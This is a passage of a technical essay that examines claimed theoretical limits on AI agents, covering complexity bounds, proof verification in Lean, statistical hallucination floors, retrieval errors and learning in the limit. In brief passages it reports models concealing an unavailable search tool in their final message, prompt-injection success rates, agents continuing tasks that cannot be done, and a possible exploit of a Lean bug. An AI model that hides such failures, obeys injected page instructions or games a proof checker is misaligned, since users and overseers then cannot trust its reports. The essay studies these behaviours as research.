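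$$\mathsf{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathsf{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}).$$

In words, a slightly larger budget always solves strictly more problems, so every fixed budget leaves some solvable problems out of reach.

Le and colleagues pad the input instead of using diagonalisation, because it isn't clear what it would mean for one transformer to read another's description and simulate it. They start from the earlier results, which imply that transformers can solve more problems with a budget of $r^9$ than with $r$. Suppose that raising the budget from $r$ to $r^{1+\varepsilon}$ added nothing. Take a problem that a transformer can solve with a budget of $r^{1+2\varepsilon}$, and add a long row of asterisks to every input. The work stays the same but the input is longer, so relative to the new length the work fits within $r^{1+\varepsilon}$. By supposition, a budget of $r$ is then enough for the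 padded problem. A transformer given the original input can write the asterisks itself and use the faster method, so going from $r^{1+\varepsilon}$ to $r^{1+2\varepsilon}$ adds nothing either. Repeating the argument extends this to $r^9$, which contradicts the earlier results.

Sikka and Sikka point to a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, so a model that must write out every move may well run out of tokens. A model with a code tool only has to write a program of a few lines that prints them all.

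### A route through 20 cities

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list. Sikka and Sikka use it to argue that agents can't verify each other's work. They say that a verifier without precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations must compare a claimed route with all $(n-1)!/2$ possible routes through $n$ cities to confirm that it is the shortest. For 20 cities, that is about $6 \times 10^{16}$ routes, which would take almost two years to compare at a billion routes per second.

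But nobody has to compare them all. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published an exact method that uses no bounds or heuristics. Choose a starting city. For every set $S$ of other cities and every city $j$ in $S$, let $C(S, j)$ be the length of the shortest path that leaves the start, visits all of $S$ and ends at $j$. If $S$ contains only $j$, this is the distance from the start. Otherwise

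$$C(S, j) = \min_{i \in S,\, i \neq j} \big[\, C(S \setminus \{j\},\, i) + d(i, j) \,\big],$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the distance between $i$ and $j$. The method works up from small sets to large ones, and finally adds the distance back to the start. Suppose that a salesman leaves Copenhagen, visits Odense, Aarhus and Aalborg in some order and ends up in Esbjerg. Once the method has the shortest way to do that, it never has to consider the other orders again, whatever comes afterwards.

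This takes about $n^2 \cdot 2^n$ steps, which is roughly $4 \times 10^8$ for 20 cities, or less than a second at a billion steps per second. Llama's single pass over 17 tokens took about 260 times as many operations. An agent with a code tool can run the calculation and compare the result with the claimed route. The model only has to write a short, well-known program. In the loop set out earlier, the search happens in the harness's execution $E$, not in the model $M$, so a bound on $M$ doesn't apply to it.

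Held and Karp's method still takes exponential time, and each extra city roughly doubles the work. For 60 cities it would take about 130,000 years at the same speed. Researchers know of no method that solves every case quickly, and a code tool doesn't change that. The limit is less severe in practice because it applies to the worst case. Specialised software has found the shortest tour for one case with 85,900 points and proved that it is the shortest. A slightly longer route is also often good enough. If the direct way between two cities is never longer than a detour, a fast method by Nicos Christofides guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the shortest.

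When neither helps, an agent can report the best route it has found and say that it hasn't proved that route is the shortest. That answer is incomplete but not false, so it isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense, and contrary to Theorem 1, hallucination is avoidable here. Sikka and Sikka are right to urge caution if the agent is likely to claim a proof it doesn't have, but that likelihood depends on how developers trained the agent, and complexity theory doesn't determine it.

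### Checking an answer without redoing the work

Sikka and Sikka write that "verification of a task is often harder than the task itself". In their travelling-salesman example it can't be much harder, because a verifier can always find the shortest route itself and compare its length with that of the proposed route. Verification can be harder when the task is only to produce something with a certain property. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can determine whether any given program halts.

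Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Suppose we want to know whether there is a round trip through a set of cities that is shorter than 1,000 km. If someone produces one, a verifier only has to check that it visits every city and add up the distances. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. A "no" answer may be much harder to support, because researchers know of no short evidence, in general, that every route is at least 1,000 km long. Sikka and Sikka's example is of this harder kind, because proving that a route is the shortest means showing that no other route is shorter.

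They also claim that checking the solution to a cubic-time problem generally takes at least cubic time. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample if it counts as cubic-time because the schoolbook method takes that long. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check whether $AB = C$, which compares $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$ for a random list $x$ of zeros and ones. If $C$ is wrong, the two differ with probability at least one half, so 20 independent trials miss an error less than one time in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while the 20 trials take about 60 million.

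Mathematical proof shows the same difference on a far larger scale. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The proof shows that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for about 88 hours, and OpenAI said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

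OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) adds that the agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which took roughly 130 billion passes through the model, where Theorem 1 would have allowed for one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces their approach to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, has questioned whether OpenAI's models benefited from drafts that he and Alpöge had put into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work, but says it can't rule out that data derived from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models.

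A second model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Most of the difficulty of finding a proof lies in the failed attempts, but the checker only has to confirm that each step of the finished proof follows from earlier steps. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in the slides *Lean* that users only need to trust a small program called the kernel, and that several independent kernels exist. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that OpenAI posted the Lean version publicly, so anyone can repeat the check without trusting the company or its agents.

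Until recently, writing such a proof took too much work to be practical. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) starts from a 2005 estimate of 40 hours per textbook page and assumes that research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, the 166-page paper would have taken people 132,800 hours.

People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches what mathematicians set out to prove. An AI might also have exploited a bug in Lean, a possibility Rute (2025) raises in the online discussion *Checking large AI generated projects*. These problems are much smaller than the original one, but they remain. Many tasks also have no formal statement to check against. An agent can prove that a program sorts a list, but it can't prove that a holiday itinerary is pleasant, because there is no agreed definition of a pleasant itinerary.

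### Limits that rest on conjectures

Sikka and Sikka offer the Floyd–Warshall algorithm as another example of cubic complexity. It finds the shortest path between every pair of $n$ points in a network in about $n^3$ steps. For decades nobody found a method with a smaller exponent, and many researchers adopted the hypothesis that none exists. They used this hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too, by proving that a faster method for any of them would give a faster method for shortest paths.

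In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted this hypothesis with an algorithm that takes $O(n^{2.9995})$ steps when the distances are whole numbers of moderate size. They also refuted a similar hypothesis about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero, by reducing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. Claude also checked the main results in Lean.

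The algorithm uses the same connections between problems that researchers had used to argue for hardness. Earlier work had translated shortest paths and 3SUM into a question about triangles in a network: given a list of pairs of points, which pairs have a common neighbour? Multiplying two matrices answers this for every possible pair, but most of those pairs aren't on the list. The new algorithm adapts a 1982 method by Don Coppersmith and skips operations that contribute only to unlisted pairs, so it uses fewer operations than the full product has entries. Answering the triangle question faster also makes it possible to solve shortest paths and 3SUM faster.

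The improvement has almost no practical value so far. For a network of a million points, $n^{2.9995}$ is only about 0.7% smaller than $n^3$, and constant factors could easily outweigh that saving. The exponent is still well above 2, so the improvement doesn't bring the task within Sikka and Sikka's quadratic limit. But an argument that relied on the hypothesis would have looked sound in September 2026 and failed in October.

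Several of the limits depend on similar conjectures. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples of what a transformer can't do in one pass assume that certain classes of problems are strictly larger than TC⁰. The travelling-salesman problem has no polynomial-time solution if P and NP are different, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. In a reply under Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the blog's author wrote that a proof would have to be surprising because the usual tools won't work. The new shortest-path algorithm doesn't affect the conjecture that no method for CNF-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical conditions on $n$ yes-or-no variables, does substantially better than trying all $2^n$ combinations.

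Other limits have been proved. A list of all 20-letter strings from a 26-letter alphabet has about $2 \times 10^{28}$ entries, and no algorithm can shorten it. Sikka and Sikka also mention Petri nets, diagrams that engineers use to model processes running at the same time. Researchers proved in 2021 that the time needed to decide whether such a net can reach a given state grows, in the worst case, faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. That bound applies to conventional software as well as to an AI agent with every tool available.

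## Does looking facts up remove the statistical floor on hallucination?

The limits discussed so far come from computation, but a model can also fail because it lacks data. For example, it can't know a stranger's birthday if that date never appeared in its data. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that missing data sets a minimum hallucination rate for certain models, whereas the computability proof doesn't establish a minimum rate.

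The result covers base models, which have learned to predict text from a large collection (pretraining) but haven't had the further training that turns them into assistants (post-training). Looking a fact up removes the minimum hallucination rate for that fact, and so does answering "I don't know". The remaining errors come from ordinary failures, such as a search that finds nothing or a model that misreads a page. No theorem sets a minimum rate for these failures, but some measured rates are high.

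### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, which no rule determines. Their example is what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch last Tuesday. A birthday is also arbitrary, but "572 is less than 120,523" isn't, because a model can learn the rules of arithmetic. They also assume ideal training data, in which every document is true, contains at most one arbitrary fact, and is sampled independently from the same source.

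Even ideal data leaves some facts out. Kalai and Vempala estimate how much is missing with the Good-Turing method, which goes back to Alan Turing and was published by I. J. Good in 1953. The estimate is the share of examples whose fact appears exactly once in the data.

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't contain that person's birthday. A new mention from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so about 20% of new mentions should concern birthdays that the data doesn't contain.

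The other ingredient is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if, for any probability $z$, the statements it produces with probability $z$ each make up, on average, a fraction $z$ of real text.

Put these together and hallucination follows. About 20% of the birthday statements in real text concern birthdays the model has never seen, so a calibrated model gives roughly that much probability to statements it hasn't seen. It has no way of telling which of them are true, and nearly all of them are false. With 99% probability over possible training sets, and assuming that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true, the bound is

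$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears once and $n$ is the number of examples. With a million examples the last term is 0.7 percentage points. The term before it is tiny for statements about lunch, because there are vastly more false ones than true ones. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 82 points, so this version of the bound implies nothing about them. A later version fixes this.

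The estimate varies with the kind of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches each describe a lunch recorded nowhere else, a calibrated model invents about half of the lunches it describes. Titles of academic papers are different because they also appear in CVs, indexes and other papers' references. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for models to invent references, although a model may still do so if it is too small to store them all.

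### Judging a statement and producing one

In 2025 Kalai and Vempala generalised the result with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, in a paper for OpenAI. They showed how to use a language model to classify statements as valid or invalid. If the model would classify them poorly, it must also produce errors when it generates text.

Every plausible statement belongs either to a set $V$ of valid statements or to a set $E$ of errors. Let $p$ be the distribution of the training text, which contains only valid statements, and $\hat{p}$ the distribution of the model's output. The model's error rate, $\text{err} = \hat{p}(E)$, is the probability that it produces an error.

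Now set the model a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements come from $p$, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from $E$. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects it otherwise. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of test statements that it misjudges, and $A$ for the set of all statements it accepts. Then

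$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|.$$

The quantity $\delta$ is a simple measure of miscalibration. It compares how often accepted statements come up in the model's output with how often they come up in the training text. The proof is short:

1. The judge makes a mistake when it rejects a valid statement or accepts an error. Each kind of statement makes up half the test, so $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = (1 - p(A)) + |E \cap A|/|E|$.
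2. The model gives every accepted error a probability above $1/|E|$. It therefore produces accepted errors at least $|E \cap A|/|E|$ of the time.
3. The model produces rejected statements with probability $1 - \hat{p}(A)$, which is at least $1 - p(A) - \delta$. At most $|V|$ of them are valid, and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so valid ones account for at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest are errors.
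4. Adding the errors from steps 2 and 3 gives the bound.

Suppose there are 1,000 people and the training text always gives a birthday. The model mentions everyone equally often. It has learned 800 of the birthdays and gives those correctly, but picks one of 365 dates at random for the other 200 people. There are 364,000 possible errors and 2,000 valid statements, because each person has 364 wrong dates, one correct date, and the valid answer "I don't know this person's birthday".

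The judge's threshold is 1 in 364,000. The model gives each date for an unknown person a probability of 1 in 365,000, just under the threshold, so the judge rejects all of these dates, including the 200 correct ones. It misjudges a fifth of the valid statements, which make up half the test, and none of the errors, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 0.1$. The accepted statements make up 80% of both the training text and the model's output, so $\delta = 0$. The bound is $0.2 - 2{,}000/364{,}000 - 0$, or about 19.5%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

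Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. Suppose the accepted statements make up 80% of the training text but only 70% of the model's output. The model would predict the text better if it gave all of these statements slightly higher probabilities. Pretraining consists of small improvements to prediction, so it should remove most of this gap.

The OpenAI team also derived a new version of the bound for facts that appear once, which allows for questions and for "I don't know". With 99% probability,

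$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the share of the $N$ training examples that contain the only answer to their question, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For birthdays $|E_c|$ is 364. If 20% of the examples are the only ones for their person and $N$ is a billion, a calibrated model gets at least 18.9% of birthdays wrong. With only a million examples the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%, but this is because the bound is loose for small $N$, not because less data helps. The team also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is close to $\text{sr}$, so nobody can prove a much higher minimum for models of this kind.

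### Saying "I don't know"

If the model in the example says "I don't know" about the 200 people whose birthdays it hasn't learned, its error rate falls to zero. The bound still holds because $\delta$ rises to 0.2. The model now always produces statements above the threshold, but these statements make up only 80% of the training text. The theorem therefore allows a model to be free of errors, but only if it isn't well calibrated in this sense.

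The statistical floor applies only to models that closely imitate their training text. The OpenAI team points out that a database of questions and answers, with a calculator and a default reply of "I don't know", never hallucinates. In a talk about the OpenAI paper, Vempala said post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Post-training does change calibration. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and noticeably less so after post-training.

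Hallucination persists anyway, and the team blames the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns, so training a model to do well on such tests trains it to guess. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the team checked score this way.

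Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $c$ then expects to score

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if $c$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, and a model that is 80% sure should abstain. The team wants the target in the instructions because no single model is best at every target if the target is secret. They would also add these penalties to the established benchmarks, since a separate test for hallucination does little good if the better-known tests still reward guessing.

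This seems like a good explanation of why assistants guess, but it doesn't prove that all post-training must encourage guessing. A company can penalise wrong answers in its own training however public benchmarks score them, and some of the results below suggest that companies now differ a lot in how much they do this.

### What a search changes

The bound for facts that appear once assumes that a method sees $N$ training examples and has no other information about the answers. This is a form of the closed-model assumption. Searching violates this assumption, because a page about a person can contain a date that the training data lacks.

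The more general bound still holds when a model reads a retrieved page, since it applies to any distribution of outputs. But a model with the right page in its context can easily judge which date is valid, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ and the minimum error rate can both be close to zero.

Whether looking facts up removes the statistical floor depends on what the system searches. Kalai and Vempala recommend consulting a database of facts, even one built only from the training data. This helps with facts that the data contained but the model didn't store, such as titles of papers. It can't supply facts that the data never contained, like a person's birthday, and those missing facts are the source of the floor. To get them, the system needs a source with new information, such as the web, a company's records or the person concerned.

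A rough formula shows what replaces the old minimum. Let $u$ be the share of questions that the model can't answer from memory, and $f$ the share of those for which the search returns a relevant page. Let $w$ be how often a relevant page still leads to a wrong answer, and $a$ how often the model abstains when it finds no relevant page. If guesses are nearly always wrong, the error rate on these questions adds

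$$u\,\big[(1-f)(1-a) + f\,w\big]$$

to the total. Take $u = 20\%$, $f = 90\%$ and $w = 5\%$ as an illustration. If the model always guesses when the search fails, errors on these questions come to 2.9% of all questions, compared with about 20% without search. If it always abstains instead, they come to 0.9%. Searching can also do harm. If a misleading page spoils the answer to 1% of the questions that the model already knew, this adds another 0.8 points.

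None of these quantities has a proven minimum, but each can be large:

- **Missing pages.** Much of what people want to know isn't online, and a fact that appeared only once in a vast collection of web text may not be easy to find again. The OpenAI team, under the heading "Search (and reasoning) are not panaceas", notes that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.
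- **False sources.** A faithful reader repeats whatever mistakes a page contains. The page can also contain instructions from an attacker. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), outside testers estimated that attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- **Wrong searches.** The user may ask about phones and mean landlines, while the system looks up mobile phones. The OpenAI paper leaves such cases out of its definition of an error, because the question and the answer alone don't reveal the mistake. A system that can ask the user which kind of phone they mean has a way to avoid it.
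- **Misread results.** Models sometimes add facts that a document doesn't contain, even when their instructions tell them to use only that document. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why this has to happen, since a checker can compare the answer with the document and filter out the additions.

Some errors don't come from missing facts. When the OpenAI team asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. A web search is little help here. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably gets the right answer by spelling the word out.

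OpenAI's system card also describes a test in which the company gave models a task that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that discourage such deception in its own products, so the result reflects the models' default behavior rather than what ChatGPT users see. Still, a tenfold difference between one model and the next suggests that $a$ depends heavily on training.

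### Innovation, contested facts and the open world

Some more recent arguments try to show that hallucination is harder to avoid than this. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model can avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. In their terms, a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. All the training data is assumed to be true, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. They prove that the converse almost always holds. If at most $K$ statements are true, and every statement in the set $U$ of unseen statements is equally likely to be true given the training data, then a model that innovates also hallucinates with probability at least $1 - K/|U|$.

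They also bound the hallucination rate. For the 200 people with unknown birthdays, 200 of the 73,000 possible statements are true, so $K/|U|$ is about 0.27%. With 95% probability, at least 94.5% of what the model asserts about these birthdays is false, no matter how much data about other people it trained on. The bound doesn't involve calibration. In this framework, a model avoids hallucination entirely only if it never produces a statement it hasn't seen.

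But a tool-using system can copy a new statement from a reliable page. The statement counts as innovation because it wasn't in the training data, yet it is true. The proof doesn't cover this case because, given the page, one unseen statement is far more likely to be true than the others. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on outputs could reduce hallucination while innovation continues. Their experiment also used much simpler models than current systems do. The models chose each word based on the few words before it, were trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and were tested on whether their output could pass as a review.

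Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the limit inside the model. The main theorem treats the model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge, who compete to influence the answer. An ideal answer would have four properties:

- truthful reporting of what the components know
- semantic information conservation, so that the answer doesn't contain more confidence than the components' knowledge supports
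- participation of every relevant source of knowledge
- knowledge-constrained optimality, i.e. the answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows

If the components all hold some relevant fact and compete to assert it, no way of combining their reports has all four properties. Karpowicz proves related results for components that report probabilities and for a simplified transformer.

In one of Karpowicz's examples, a model has information that two countries held trade talks but none about the outcome. Its answer can acknowledge the gap, which many users will find unsatisfying, or include an invented 15% cut in tariffs. With a tool call, the answer can give the real outcome. It then contains information that none of the model's components had, which breaks the conservation property if we count only what those components supplied. This is harmless, and it is the purpose of the search.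 The theorem can still apply to the pass in which the model reads the page, since its components have to combine their reports there too.

Even then, the theorem doesn't imply that the answer is false, and Karpowicz explicitly says that a correct answer can come with excess confidence. A program can sometimes check whether an answer goes beyond the given evidence, but that evidence may itself be wrong. The distinction between a supported answer and a true one is useful to anyone who relies on citations, but the theorem is a much weaker result than "hallucination can't be controlled".

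Bowen Xu's open-world argument, introduced with the computability proof, concerns facts outside any past experience. Xu distinguishes false memorisation, where a model contradicts its own training data, from false generalisation, where it wrongly extends a pattern to a new case. Looking things up can correct false memorisation. It can also correct a false generalisation if somebody has already recorded the right answer, but this isn't possible for events that haven't happened yet.

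Abstaining would also avoid these errors, but Xu doesn't want a machine that answers only what it has memorised. A system told that $1 + 1 = 2$ and that $x \cdot 2 = x + x$ should be able to work out $1 \cdot 2$ rather than reply "I don't know". This is a fair objection to abstaining on everything new, but it doesn't apply to birthdays, where there is no pattern to extend. Most real questions fall somewhere between these two cases.

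### Error rates from memory and with browsing

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark by Declan Jackson and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, scores models roughly as the OpenAI team recommends. Models answer difficult factual questions from memory in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They gain points for right answers, lose points for wrong ones, and are not penalized for declining to answer. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

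The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how a model responds when it lacks the correct answer, not how often it is wrong overall. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder set of questions from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and the best net score, 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers, at 68%, but its net score was 46.

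The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so these figures imply roughly the following results:

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

(The first row doesn't add up to 100% because of rounding.) Fable answered more questions correctly but gave more than four times as many wrong answers. If all models of this kind had the same fixed minimum hallucination rate, we would expect the model with more knowledge to make fewer errors. Here the difference comes mostly from how often each model abstains.

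Other results fit this pattern. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, ranked first for accuracy on the older version of the benchmark but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't have the right one. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

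The lowest hallucination rate fell from 17% in an April 2026 snapshot from Artificial Analysis to 4% in the autumn. These figures don't measure the size of the improvement, because the question set changed in between. The new set left out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it.

Published hallucination rates are much lower with browsing on, but they come from different tests. In 2025 OpenAI measured a rate of about 1% for gpt-5-thinking with browsing on, using three sets of prompts that ask for long factual answers. A long answer contains many easy claims along with the hard ones, while AA-Omniscience picks difficult questions, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of browsing. Measuring that effect would require giving the same model the same questions with search on and off.

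OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It checked whether the new response contained any error and whether it repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and repeated fewer of the reported ones, especially with little time to reason. OpenAI selected these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so it warns that the rates don't apply to ordinary use. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. The comparison between the two models is probably more informative than either model's error rate alone.

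### Wrong tools and missing tools

A system has to call the right tool before it can look anything up, and it can hallucinate at that step too. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B, about 1,000 requests along with lists of tools, each containing one that could do the job. Llama chose a wrong or nonexistent tool 22.8% of the time, and Qwen 19.4%. When they replaced the right tool with an equivalent one under another name, the rates rose to 50.4% and 47.6%.

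To find out why, they removed the tool lists and asked six models which tool they would call. On average, a model named the tool it chose most often for a request in 61% to 78% of attempts, although the prompt didn't mention it. The models had evidently learned these names in training. Errors were rare when the current list matched a model's habit, but when the two conflicted, errors rose with the strength of the habit. This is much like misreading a retrieved page, because the model relies on what it learned in training even though the correct information is in the context.

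Fixing the problem for one set of tools can make it worse for others. Qi and colleagues tested five existing methods, all of which reduced errors with the standard tools. But each method slightly increased the average error rate across six versions of the tool lists. Their own method detects conflicts between the model's habits and the tool list, then increases the model's attention to the list. It reduced the average error rate by 23.7 percentage points. The models tested were small, and the rates may be much lower for the largest ones. A harness can also catch some errors with ordinary software by rejecting calls to tools that don't exist. A call to a real tool that does the wrong thing is harder to catch.

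Sometimes the right tool isn't available. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* tested nine models on 1,036 tasks that became infeasible when the researchers removed a necessary tool, such as the one that makes payments. The researchers told each model to judge first whether the task was feasible and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. The false-continue rates, which measure how often the models went ahead anyway, ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for the worst model. Human reviewers checked a sample of 283 tasks and agreed that about 94% were infeasible, so mislabelled tasks can explain only a small part of these rates.

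The rate depended heavily on the type of task. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly continued with 29.4% of the tasks in a function-calling set, but with 99.1% of those in a set of simulated customer-service conversations for shops and airlines. An agent that continues may still discover the problem later and report it, so continuing doesn't always lead to a false statement. But until the agent notices that a tool is missing, it has little reason to abstain.

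The system's design made a large difference too. Splitting the work between one agent that planned and another that carried out the plan lowered the average false-continue rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. Letting the models reason before they answered also helped.

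## Does feedback on mistakes make an unlearnable problem learnable?

A tool-using system can also find out that it was wrong when a test fails, a compiler rejects its code, or a user complains. In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that this kind of information can make a problem solvable that no learner could solve without it. More recent theorems extend the result to producing text and detecting hallucinations.

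Feedback on mistakes makes many otherwise unlearnable problems learnable, but the theorems assume that the feedback is always right and, in most cases, never runs out. Real feedback falls well short of this. It can still help a great deal, though it seldom proves that no mistakes remain.

### Correct examples alone

In Gold's setting, a language is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the true statements about some subject. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is correct. It receives information one piece at a time and guesses the language after each piece. It succeeds if, after some finite time, all its guesses are the same and correct. Researchers call this identification in the limit.

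Gold compared two sources of information. A "text" is a sequence of strings from the language, in any order, that eventually includes all of them. An "informant" labels every possible string, one at a time, as belonging to the language or not. According to Gold's abstract, which the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography reproduces, an informant is enough to learn the context-sensitive languages, a broad class of formal languages, but a text isn't enough even for the regular languages, which finite-state machines can recognise.

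*Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (Mansouri, Pour and colleagues, 2026) shows why with a family of languages. Suppose a shop's discount codes are positive whole numbers. Either every number is a valid code, or every number except one is. The learner sees only valid codes.

To defeat any learner, an adversary holds back code 1 and shows the learner 2, 3, 4 and so on. If this went on forever, the right answer would be "every number except 1", so the learner has to guess that at some point. When it does, the adversary shows it code 1, then holds back the next number it hasn't seen and keeps showing it others until it guesses that this number is the invalid one. The adversary repeats this forever. The learner eventually sees every number, so the right answer is "every number", but it has guessed wrong infinitely many times.

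With labels, the learner can guess "every number" until it sees a code labelled invalid, then switch to "every number except that one". It changes its guess at most once. A single invalid code rules out "every number", which no valid code can do.

### Producing valid output without knowing the rule

A language model doesn't have to name the language it has learned, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) set an easier task in *Language Generation in the Limit*. The learner sees only correct examples, gets no feedback, and has to produce a new string each time. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages. A collection is countable if its members fit on a numbered list, even an endless one.

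For the discount codes, the learner can produce any unseen code except the smallest. If code 5 is invalid, it will never appear among the examples, while codes 1 to 4 eventually will. From then on, 5 is the smallest unseen code, so the learner avoids it. If every code is valid, the learner still avoids the smallest unseen code, which does no harm.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method is similar. They call a candidate critical if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier candidate that fits. After $t$ examples, the learner generates from the last critical candidate among the first $t$ on the list. The examples eventually rule out every earlier candidate that doesn't contain the true language. After that, the true language is critical and any later critical candidate lies inside it, so everything the learner produces is valid. The more obvious approach, which Kalavasis, Mehrotra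 and Velegkas (2024) describe in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, is to generate from the first candidate that fits the examples, but this fails because examples never rule out a candidate that is too large.

This doesn't contradict the proof that every computable model hallucinates about some truth. Here the learner has a list that includes the truth, chooses what to produce instead of answering a question it is given, and may make mistakes for any finite length of time.

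The restriction to countable collections matters too. Suppose the language consists of correct birthdays for an endless series of people. Each person's birthday could be any date, so no numbered list can contain every combination. Whenever the learner states a birthday it hasn't seen, an adversary can decide that the person was born on another day. The learner then never gets an unseen birthday right, which is a worst-case analogue of the statistical floor for base models. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, prove that such collections exist. They also show that for every error rate above zero, there is a collection on which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no lower.

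### Valid output and complete output

A learner can keep its output valid by producing only a small part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that their algorithm may at first produce strings that don't belong to the language, and later produce strings from an ever narrower part of it. Machine-learning researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

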